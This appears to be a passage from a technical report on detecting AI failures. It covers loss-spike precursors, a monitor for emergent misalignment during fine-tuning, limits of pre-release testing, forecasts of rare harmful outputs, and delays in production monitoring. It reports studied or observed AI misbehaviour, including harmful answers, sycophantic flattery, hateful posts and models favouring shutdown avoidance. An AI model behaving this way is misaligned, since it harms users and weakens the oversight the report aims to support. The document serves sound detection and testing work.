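A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the customer. Scoring also doesn't explain every abrupt change. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of language models that learn to fill in missing words. A pattern of internal connections that follows grammar can appear within a short stretch of training, after the model has already learned simpler associations. This change happens inside the network, so the choice of score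 can't create it. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring both the score and the mechanism, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company can measure the mechanism.

### Warning signals for loss spikes

Grokking experiments use tiny networks, but the largest training runs also have sudden problems, such as *loss spikes*, which are abrupt jumps in a model's prediction error. Many spikes pass within a few training steps, but after others, engineers have to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

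The simple model above applies almost directly to training. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *h*, a training step with learning rate η turns a deviation *x* into (1 − ηh)x, plus noise from the choice of examples. So *a* equals 1 − ηh, and training becomes unstable when *h* exceeds 2/η, where *a* is −1 rather than 1. The variance still rises, because its formula contains a², but each step overshoots and lands on the opposite side of the valley, so the autocorrelation falls towards −1. A monitor set to detect rising autocorrelation would miss the instability.

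*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates such overshooting with a model of only two parameters. Its learning rate is 0.95, so the limit on curvature is 2.11. When training starts at a point where the curvature is above this limit, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the model then settles where the curvature is 2.01. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether spikes in large runs come from crossing this limit or from escaping a valley. This matters for warning because a run could approach the limit gradually, while an escape from a valley might happen by chance.

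The best evidence from a very large training run offers little hope of early warning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of an open model with 375 billion parameters over 450,000 steps, with 376 spikes, including those on discarded branches. The model's developers tested whether the size of the gradient predicted spikes. In the last ten steps before a spike, each standard deviation of increase in gradient size (on a logarithmic scale) nearly doubled the odds of a spike. Between 11 and 100 steps before, gradient size had no predictive value. The developers suspect that even the late rise may be part of the spike.

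In one training run, a precursor may have existed somewhere other than in the loss. The loss rose about twentyfold, to roughly 18, near step 199,555, and the training system returned to the checkpoint from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked again within a few steps. The run got past this point only after engineers went back to step 196,000. The later checkpoint seems to have already contained the instability, although the loss was still normal. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) similarly distinguishes the immediate trigger of a spike from the underlying instability that makes a model susceptible to one. In software terms, the instability is latent until a batch of data triggers it.

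Loss spikes in smaller models may have a measurable precursor. Adam, a common training method, divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that this average shrank by about 0.1% per step before each spike. At that rate, the average halves in about 700 steps, which makes training steps 41% larger for the same gradient. A measure based on this mechanism matched all seven spikes in the training of a model with about 10 million parameters. Seven spikes is a small sample, and the developers of K2-Horizon tested a different quantity, so it is unclear whether this measure would have helped them.

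*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (Karlov and Kravatskiy, 2026) gives a false-alarm rate, which few of these studies do. It used only the loss history of a small transformer learning modular addition. One of its rules measures roughness, which is the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in log loss divided by the standard deviation of log loss. In a stationary series this equals √(2(1 − a)), where a is the correlation between successive values, so roughness is another form of autocorrelation. This rule gave advance warning of all 23 spikes. A more elaborate rule, based on the complexity of the loss curve, caught 22.

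Both rules gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 training steps, which would be about 110 over a run as long as K2-Horizon's. Saving an extra checkpoint at each alarm would add little work, but rolling back the model 110 times for nothing would waste a lot of training. The rate might also be quite different in a large model. When Karlov and Kravatskiy transferred a rule for detecting changes in training from a small image classifier to a larger one, it caught every case in which they had frozen most of the network, but missed other changes within the time allowed.

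### Warning signals for damaged behaviour

Training loss gives almost no warning that narrow fine-tuning is causing broad misbehaviour. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues therefore monitored the internal activity of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first found directions in this activity that correspond to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its activity had moved along each direction. A statistical model then estimated the share of misaligned answers and raised an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%.

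On unseen datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at or before the checkpoint where the answers crossed the limit. An alarm at the same checkpoint saves the work of testing the answers but gives no advance notice.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the danger is. Nearly half of the test checkpoints were dangerous, so about 98% of the alarms were correct. If only one checkpoint in a hundred were dangerous, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false at the same error rates.

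The distance a model moved along the main direction was not enough to tell safe from dangerous training. Two runs of Meta's Llama model had moved equally far, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. The monitor could separate them only because it used all seven traits. When Nghiem and colleagues changed all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, the movement reached its full size within ten steps, so its size no longer showed how far the misbehaviour had developed. They warn that a new model or training method may require recalibration.

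The speed of the change also mattered in another experiment. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) disturbed the training of an image model and tracked a measure of how its internal concepts form. After a mild disturbance, the measure departed from its healthy course about eight epochs (passes through the training data) before the model's accuracy did. After a severe one, it departed within a single batch. This is what the theory predicts for gradual and sudden changes, but the experiment had only one run per condition, and the researchers chose the thresholds afterwards. The measure also moved early in a case where accuracy later improved, so it signalled a change but not whether the change was bad.

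### Which faults could give warning

The categories from ecology and climate science fit technical faults only loosely, but they help distinguish whether monitoring the running system could give warning of a given failure.

| Kind of change | Faults that fit | Possible precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of stability | A queue close to capacity; perhaps some loss spikes | Slower recovery and rising variance |
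| Build-up to a fixed limit | A memory leak | The growing quantity itself |
| Demand that outruns adjustment | Traffic that grows faster than a company can add servers | The shortfall, but not variance or autocorrelation |
| Gradual change behind a coarse score | Some cases of misbehaviour after flawed training | A smoother score, or a measure of internal activity |
| Sudden outside change | Grok's outdated instructions; the lost connection that the press reported in Wuhan | None in the system's earlier behaviour |
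| Rare input that triggers a latent fault | CrowdStrike's 21st field; Claude's top-k bug | None until the trigger comes |
| Chance jump | A flipped bit that ruins a training run | None, though the average rate may be known |

Ashwin and colleagues point out that several mechanisms can act together. In Microsoft's outage of November 2026, for example, high traffic combined with a latent defect, and a graph of the load would have looked safe to anyone who didn't know about the defect.

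Engineers may still be able to find a fault that has no statistical precursor. An engineer could have found the mismatch in CrowdStrike's sensor by reading the code or testing a rule that used the last field. Sudden changes such as updates also differ from earthquakes because the company makes them itself, so it knows when the danger begins, even if no measurement of the running system shows it.

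## Why testing before release misses rare and shared faults

A company can test a new model, prompt or setting before release. Several of the faulty changes of 2025 and 2026 passed such tests, partly because the tests measured the wrong things. Even well-chosen tests reveal little about failures so rare that they are unlikely to occur during testing.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose every request fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A cautious tester can ask how large *p* could be while still leaving a clean run a 5% chance:

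(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The *rule of three* in statistics says that after *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, a set of *n* tests would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. The table applies the rule to a service that answers 100 million requests a day.

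| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

After 10,000 clean tests, the true number of failures may be far below 30,000 a day, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take as many clean tests as the number of requests the service handles in three days.

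### Tests that repeat one another

The rule counts independent tests, and large test sets seldom consist of those. A tester who needs 10,000 questions may write 100 templates and produce 100 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. A model that handles one variant will probably handle the next, so each further variant adds less information. The survey formula that Kohli applied to panels of AI judges also works here. With *m* variants per template and a correlation ρ between the results of two variants of the same template, the *effective sample size* is

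n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 tests provide as much information as 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 198, independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%, or 1.5 million failures a day. Adding more variants would hardly help, because 100 templates with this correlation can never provide more information than 200 independent tests. Adding another 100 templates would double the equivalent number of independent tests.

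The result is only a rough guide, since the formula was made for averages, not rare events. The tester also can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because every result is the same, and has to use other tests in which something failed.

### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much results differ between variants of a question and between repeated tries. They built 136 families of four simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Eighteen models answered all 544 questions six times each, without tools.

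The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter score counts a family of four questions only if the model answers each question correctly four times. The five models averaged 86% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random would get all sixteen answers in a family right 61% of the time (0.97 to the power 16). If it always failed the same 3% of questions, it would pass about 89% of the families (0.97 to the power 4). The measured 86% is closer to the second figure, which suggests that the best models' mistakes are concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

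These two kinds of failure need different tests. One try is enough to reveal a question that the model always fails, so finding more of these takes a wider range of questions. If the model fails a question only one time in six, a single try will miss the fault 83% of the time, so the tester has to repeat the question. Single-try scores also make models look more alike than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

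Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they solved practically every family at least once. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model counts as solving a family even if it answers only one of the four questions and fails the other three every time. The top five models failed all four tries on 2% to 3% of individual questions.

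The correlation within families was low, between 0.09 and 0.20 for the twelve best models. At those values, the 10,000 template tests would be worth about 480 to 1,000 independent ones. That is more than 198, but at least nine-tenths of the apparent evidence is still repetition.

A low correlation between variants is also a problem, because success on one is then a poor guide to the others. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 answers, while the other three variants produced only 11 failures in total. A tester who chose one of those three would have thought the task safe. A second company's model would probably have failed on the same variant.

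The failure rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a service that handles only text should do better. The 86% also has no comparable human score. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly without a calculator, but each person tried a question only once and nobody tested them on the variants.

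The study also shows why grading 300 million tests would be harder than running them. One language model graded the answers, and a second checked those marked wrong. The second model flagged about 3% of these, or 0.3% of all answers, as possibly acceptable. At that rate, 300 million tests would produce about 900,000 doubtful failures, and someone would have to find the real ones among them.

### Conditions that the tests leave out

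All these bounds apply only to requests like those in the test. Let *s* be the share of real use that the tests never include. The overall failure rate is then

p = (1 − s) · p₁ + s · p₂,

where p₁ is the failure rate under the tested conditions and p₂ the rate under the others. Clean tests lower the bound on p₁ but provide no information about p₂. If the tests omit 1% of real use and the system always fails there, it will fail a million times a day however many tests it has passed. CrowdStrike's tests all had a wildcard in the 21st field, for example, so a million more of them would also have passed.

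Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, insist that test cases be statistically representative of real use. They point out that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

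Engineers in other fields can allow for unknown conditions with a safety margin, because a bridge that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 30. According to Littlewood and Strigini, software lacks this continuity because it fails on specific combinations of events, not at some level of stress. A program that works with 20 fields and with 200 may still crash with 21.

Shared faults are especially easy to miss in testing because their trigger often affects all requests at once or none. For example, two services might each fail on one request in 10,000 over the long run. The first fails at random, while the second works perfectly except on one day in 10,000, when a shared component breaks and every answer is wrong. Running 10,000 tests on an ordinary day has a 63% chance of finding a failure in the first service and no chance of finding one in the second. With this kind of fault, tests run on the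 same day and configuration either all pass or all fail, so 10,000 tests reveal no more about the fault than one.

Testing units separately has a similar weakness. A robotaxi can complete thousands of test drives without showing that the remote help queue will overflow when hundreds of cars need help at once.

### The limits of proving very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in thirty years.

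Testing can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

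Some engineers hoped to save time with *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the improvement after each repair. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would meet the airliner standard. But the last bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

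Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A bad repair can also introduce a new fault of any size, and only a long period without failures can show that a repair has not done so.

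They also worked out what a failure-free period is worth to somebody with no other knowledge of the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Judging by the test alone, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting a million. Anyone confident that it will last a million hours needs good reasons beyond the test.

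A good track record adds less confidence than people tend to think. If *n* earlier products all met their target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no other knowledge. A company whose last ten updates met their target would still have a 1-in-12 chance, or about 8%, of missing it with the next. Even this assumes that the new update resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

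Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem, as Butler and Finelli show with three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two or more would fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose a shared mistake instead makes two of them fail together once in ten million hours. Joint failures would then be more than 300 times as frequent as calculated, but a team that tested the system for a hundred years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing none.

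The exception is a system that can be tested much faster than it is used. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it could reach the airliner standard after 1.3 years of testing. An AI company can also test faster than real time by running many copies of its model. But a service with 100 million daily requests has little room to run tests faster than users send them, and a new version may replace the tested one within weeks.

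### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because a tester can measure how close they came to failing. A model that gives a good answer may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing.

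Their method starts by measuring each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will respond to it with the unwanted behaviour. The researchers either sample many answers or calculate the probability of a specific bad answer directly from the model's token probabilities. They then convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which spreads out the tiny values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a straight line:

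ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line to a larger *n*. The table shows an invented example.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | Forecast |
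| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | Forecast |

If the trend is a straight line, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst query's probability by the same factor, which in this example is one half. The worst of 1,000 queries would produce the behaviour one time in 10,000, so a tester who asked each query once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it one time in ten.

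Most of the experiments tested whether Claude models would give out dangerous information. The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, they did so 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

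In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researchers gave a Claude model system prompts for different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as avoiding shutdown. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average. A company most needs a forecast when no test prompt has made the model favour the bad option, and in those cases the average error was 14 points.

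Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries come from the same population as real ones, and did not study what happens when use changes. They checked forecasts only up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested, but a popular service may handle a hundred thousand times as many as its test set contains. The fitted line also depends on just ten values, so a different sample of queries could shift it.

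A more basic limit for technical faults is that the method needs the worst test queries to show some sign of the problem. If a fault has no effect until a particular batch size or data field triggers it, every test query may have an elicitation probability of practically zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In an older line of work, researchers try to calculate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, compared two approaches in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

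*Importance sampling* makes a rare event more common in the test than in real use, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Suppose a fault can occur only in requests that contain a certain word, and one request in a million contains it. A tester writes 1,000 requests, half of them with the word, and 50 fail. The word is 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 / (1,000 × 500,000), or one in ten million. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million requests to find a single failure.

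In general, if real inputs *x* have probability p(x) and test inputs have probability q(x), the estimate is the average of

p(x) / q(x)

over all tests, with successes counted as zero. The difficulty is knowing which inputs to make more common. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that raised the score of the rare output.

*Activation extrapolation* estimates how often a model will produce a rare output without needing to find an input that causes it. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on about 65,000 random inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined every first part with every second part, which gave more than four billion artificial records, and counted how many would produce the rare output. The count is reliable only if the two parts are independent, and parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

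They tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare outputs were single tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers measured these probabilities by running each model about four billion times, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling.

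These were very simple conditions. The input tokens were independent of one another, unlike the words of a real request, and the model always chose its most likely token. The scoring was also generous. Some methods often estimated a probability of zero, which would have made the penalty infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which a company with a new model would not have.

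Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the adjustment with a score that stays finite at zero. They also broke the rare event into a chain of likelier ones. An event with a probability of one in 100 million, for example, can be split into eight steps that each happen one time in ten. Their program takes a set of internal states, keeps those in which the rare token comes closest to being chosen, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each threshold.

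When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method beat the best earlier method on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because its estimates tend to be too high. A company worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer that bias, even though it would hold back some safe releases.

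In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from ordinary chat models to study how answers to a single query vary by chance. When a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests.

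To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make bad answers common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, where direct sampling would usually find no bad answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts. However, building the altered model requires examples of the bad behaviour, so a tester has to know what kind of failure to look for.

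Harmless rewordings of a query could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another. Angell and colleagues therefore estimated the risk for many queries. Like Jones and colleagues, they used extreme value theory to predict the average and worst risk among queries they had not tested.

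## Why monitoring in use notices AI failures late

Real users supply far more cases than any tester, so a fault that every test before release missed can still come to light in use. It often does so late, because the company first has to record something about an answer, find out whether it was right, combine the result with others and get an alarm to someone who will act.

### From a wrong answer to an alarm

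Response times and error counts are the easiest things to record, but they measure only whether and how quickly answers arrive, not whether they are correct. A language model takes as long to produce a wrong token as a right one, so a fault that makes 5% of a million daily answers wrong can leave both measures unchanged. A fault that makes answers much longer will slow the service, but a routing or rounding error can make answers wrong without changing their length.

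If the company saves the answers, it can check them later, as far as its privacy rules allow, but somebody still has to judge them. Users judge some of them unasked, but their complaints are hard to interpret. Suppose a subtle fault leads 400 people a day to notice something wrong, and one in ten of them complains. If the company normally gets 2,000 complaints a day, that number varies by about 45 (the square root of 2,000) through chance alone, so 40 extra complaints don't stand out. Over ten days, the fault adds 400 complaints and the chance variation is about 140, so the increase is noticeable if nothing else has changed.

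It may also take a long time to find out whether an AI system's answer was right. If a coding assistant's mistake crashes the program, it shows up within seconds. But a bank learns whether it was right to lend only when the customer repays or defaults, and it never learns what the applicants it rejected would have done. If outcomes take 90 days to learn, a fault that lasts 30 days has been over for two months before the first evidence of it appears. Reid and colleagues point out that for long-range plans, there is no ground truth for checking whether a plan was the best one.

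Averaging can then hide a failure that the judgments recorded. If accuracy for 2% of users falls from 90% to 60%, the overall figure falls by only 0.6 percentage points. The average can even rise while accuracy falls on both easy and hard questions, if the share of easy questions grows. For example, a model that answers 95% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones correctly scores 85% overall when it receives equal numbers of each. If a fault lowers both figures by one point in the same week that easy questions grow to 60% of the traffic, the overall score rises to 86%.

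Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to monitor. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the system's answers fell to less than a sixth of its starting level.

Someone then has to decide whether a bad number justifies action. Bajaj proposes settling this in advance with a "failure budget". A system that decides on credit or sorts medical patients may have at most one failure per 1,000 requests, with serious failures counting double or triple, while an internal search tool may have twenty per 1,000. This would spare engineers an argument during an incident. But the formula counts only observed failures, so a fault that nobody notices would use almost none of the budget. In the paper's worked example, two serious failures in 100,000 credit requests use up half the budget,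 but the formula gives 5%.

### How many graded answers it takes

Even with prompt and perfect grading, small changes take many answers to detect. To compare accuracy before and after some date, a company needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

graded answers from each period, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% *power*. For a fall from 90% to 89%, n is about 15,000. At two minutes an answer, each of the two samples would take 500 hours to grade. A very long record from before the change would roughly halve the total that the second period needs, provided that users still ask the same kinds of questions.

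The formula squares the difference, so smaller falls are much harder to detect. In August 2025, Anthropic's router sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers. The share of those answers that went from right to wrong is not public, but if it were half, overall accuracy would fall by 0.4 points, say from 90% to 89.6%. To detect this, the company would need about 90,000 graded answers from each period.

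The same fault is easy to find if the log records which server gave each answer. On the wrong servers, accuracy has fallen from 90% to 40%. Grading fewer than twenty answers from those servers and the same number from the others would usually reveal the difference, because the healthy 99.2% of the traffic is no longer averaged in with the bad answers.

The company doesn't know beforehand which servers to suspect. If it divides its traffic into 100 groups and tests each at the 5% level, about five healthy groups will look faulty by chance. It can allow for this by requiring much stronger evidence from each group, which raises the sample to about forty answers per group, or 4,000 in all, still a small fraction of 90,000. Engineers can also divide traffic by software version, type of chip or cloud platform. Dividing traffic doesn't help with a faulty system prompt that reaches every group equally,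 unless some users are still on the old version.

Repeating a fixed set of questions with known answers also reduces the number of questions needed, because they are equally hard both times. If 2% of the answers change from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 2,400 questions are enough to detect the one-point fall in accuracy. But the questions have to go through the same router and servers as users' questions, or the test will miss a routing error.

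### Why most alarms can be false

A company could make its alarm more sensitive to catch smaller changes, but it would then get more false alarms. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm on 90% of days with a fault and 5% of days without one. If faults occur on 1% of days, then over 1,000 days the monitor gives 9 real alarms on the 10 days with a fault and about 50 false ones on the other 990, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. An engineer who has checked five alarms and found nothing may reasonably take the sixth less seriously.

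A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. If the company cuts false alarms to 0.5% of healthy days without grading more answers, the same monitor will catch the fault on about 64% of faulty days, and slightly more than half of its alarms will be real.

Another option is to repeat the check on fresh answers before waking anybody. If the two checks err independently, about 77% of double alarms are real. But their errors may not be independent. If an unusual mix of questions at the start of the school year caused the first alarm, the second sample will contain the same mix.

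Watching more measures produces more false alarms. If twenty independent measures each give a false alarm on 5% of healthy days, at least one will do so on 64% of healthy days.

Daily checks also waste evidence, because each day starts from nothing. The *cumulative sum* method, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead. To detect a rise in errors from 10% to 11%, it adds ln(0.11/0.10), or 0.095, for each wrong answer and subtracts 0.011 for each right one, never letting the total fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a set height. A height of 13.8 keeps false alarms at least a million graded answers apart on average, since 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. After a real change, the expected wait is roughly

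13.8 / D,

where *D* is the average amount that each answer now adds. The table assumes that the company grades 1,000 answers a day and has tuned the method to the fall in question.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | D | Graded answers before the alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.044 | 310 | 7 hours |
| 89% | 0.00054 | 26,000 | 26 days |
| 89.6% | 0.000088 | 157,000 | 5 months |

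Here, making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the wait by only a sixth. The size of the fall affects the wait far more, and the company can't choose it.

These calculations assume that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. Pan and colleagues warn that this is often untrue of records from live AI systems, because failures come in clusters and one observation depends on the last. In 2025, for example, Claude's "sticky" routing gave some users a run of poor answers. A formula that treats the answers in such a run as independent will raise too many alarms. Last month's 90% may also be the wrong baseline after a change to the model, its tools or its documents.

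### Drift detection without correct answers

Grading is slow, so many companies also use *drift detection*, which compares today's inputs or outputs with those of an earlier period and needs no correct answers. One common measure is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) · ln(q_i / p_i),

where p_i is the earlier share of cases in category *i* and q_i is the present share. If answers used to be 20% short, 60% medium and 20% long, and are now 30%, 50% and 20%, the index is about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 calls for an investigation.

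Drift detection can catch some silent faults quickly. Even a simple form of it, such as counting Thai characters in replies to English questions, would have picked up one of the Claude faults of 2025. Bajaj recommends monitoring the length of answers, how far their meaning departs from that of earlier answers, and the age of the documents a system retrieves.

Drift detection misses any fault that doesn't change the measured shares. If a fault swaps doses between hospital patients who take the same drug, each dose still appears as often as before, so the index is zero even though every swapped dose is wrong. Drift detection also misses changes in the correct answer. If doctors lower the recommended dose and the model keeps giving the old one, neither the questions nor the answers have changed.

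Harmless changes, on the other hand, easily set off an alarm. With a million answers a day, a rise in long answers from 20.0% to 20.2% is three and a half times the typical chance variation, so a significance test would flag it. A company can therefore get alarms about trivial changes in its ungraded answers while having too few graded answers to detect a real fault.

Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives its answers an average probability of 90%, about 90% of them should be right. But a fault in the arithmetic can corrupt the probabilities along with the answers, making the estimate wrong when it is needed to detect the failure.

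### Automated graders with the same faults

A second model can grade far more answers than people can, but its mistakes blur the result. Let *s* be the share of wrong answers that the grader marks as wrong and *f* the share of right answers that it marks as wrong by mistake. If the true error rate is *p*, the grader reports

r = s · p + f · (1 − p).

With *s* at 70% and *f* at 5%, a true error rate of 10% appears as 11.5%, and one of 11% appears as 12.15%. The one-point rise has shrunk to 0.65 points, and detecting it takes about 39,000 graded answers from each period instead of 15,000. That may be a good bargain if the grader costs a fraction of a cent per answer. A company that knows *s* and *f* can also work backwards to the true rate,

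p = (r − f) / (s − f).

All of this depends on the grader recognising new errors as well as it recognised old ones. If a fault produces wrong answers that look right to the grader, the grader marks only 5% of them as wrong, the same as for right answers. The reported rate then stays at 11.5% and the corrected estimate at 10%, however many answers the company grades.

A language model that grades another model's answers may make the same mistakes as that model, because language models often share errors. If both use the same outdated document, the grader will approve answers taken from it. If both run on the same serving stack, the same compiler bug can affect both. The company may also update the grader, which shifts the scores even when the system being graded has not changed.

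The usual check is to have people also grade a small random sample, then recalculate *s* and *f* from it. The sample has to be recent, since one from before the fault would show only how well the grader recognised the old mistakes. It also has to include enough answers that the grader approved, because the shared mistakes are among those. If the fault has spoiled 1% of the answers and the grader approves nearly all of the spoiled ones, a person would have to read about a hundred approved answers, on average, to find a spoiled one.

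### Detection delays in reported incidents

Bajaj's collection of 36 public incidents gives a rough idea of how often monitoring fails. In 19 of them (53%), no alert went off, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or users' complaints. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure faults and 30 days for faults in the evaluation itself.

These numbers deserve caution. The abstract describes 50 real-world incidents, but 14 are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company experience, and the 53% excludes them. There are only four public infrastructure cases and five evaluation cases. The evaluation cases count as silent by definition, and without them the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon, an accounting system from 1999 that few people would call AI. Since the cases come mostly from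 courts, regulators and the press, they lean towards failures that did serious harm.

The time companies took to recognise a failure varied similarly in the incidents of 2024 to 2026. Where a company has not said when it recognised a failure, the table uses the time of its first countermeasure as the latest possible time.

| Failure | Detection delay | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's oversized file (2025) | 3 minutes | Error pages |
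| Waymo's queue in San Francisco (2025) | At most 55 minutes from the surge | Cars stopped in traffic |
| CrowdStrike's rule file (2024) | At most 78 minutes | Crashed computers |
| Grok's old instructions (2025) | Overnight | Hateful public posts |
| GPT-4o's flattery (2025) | 2 to 3 days | Excessive praise |
| Claude Code's length limit (2026) | At most 4 days | Slightly worse work |
| Claude's wrong chip setting (2025) | At most 8 days | Occasional foreign characters |
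| Claude's top-k bug on Haiku 3.5 (2025) | At most 9 days | Worse answers |
| Claude Code's cache bug (2026) | At most 15 days | Forgetfulness |
| Claude's routing error (2025) | About 3 weeks or more | Slightly worse answers |

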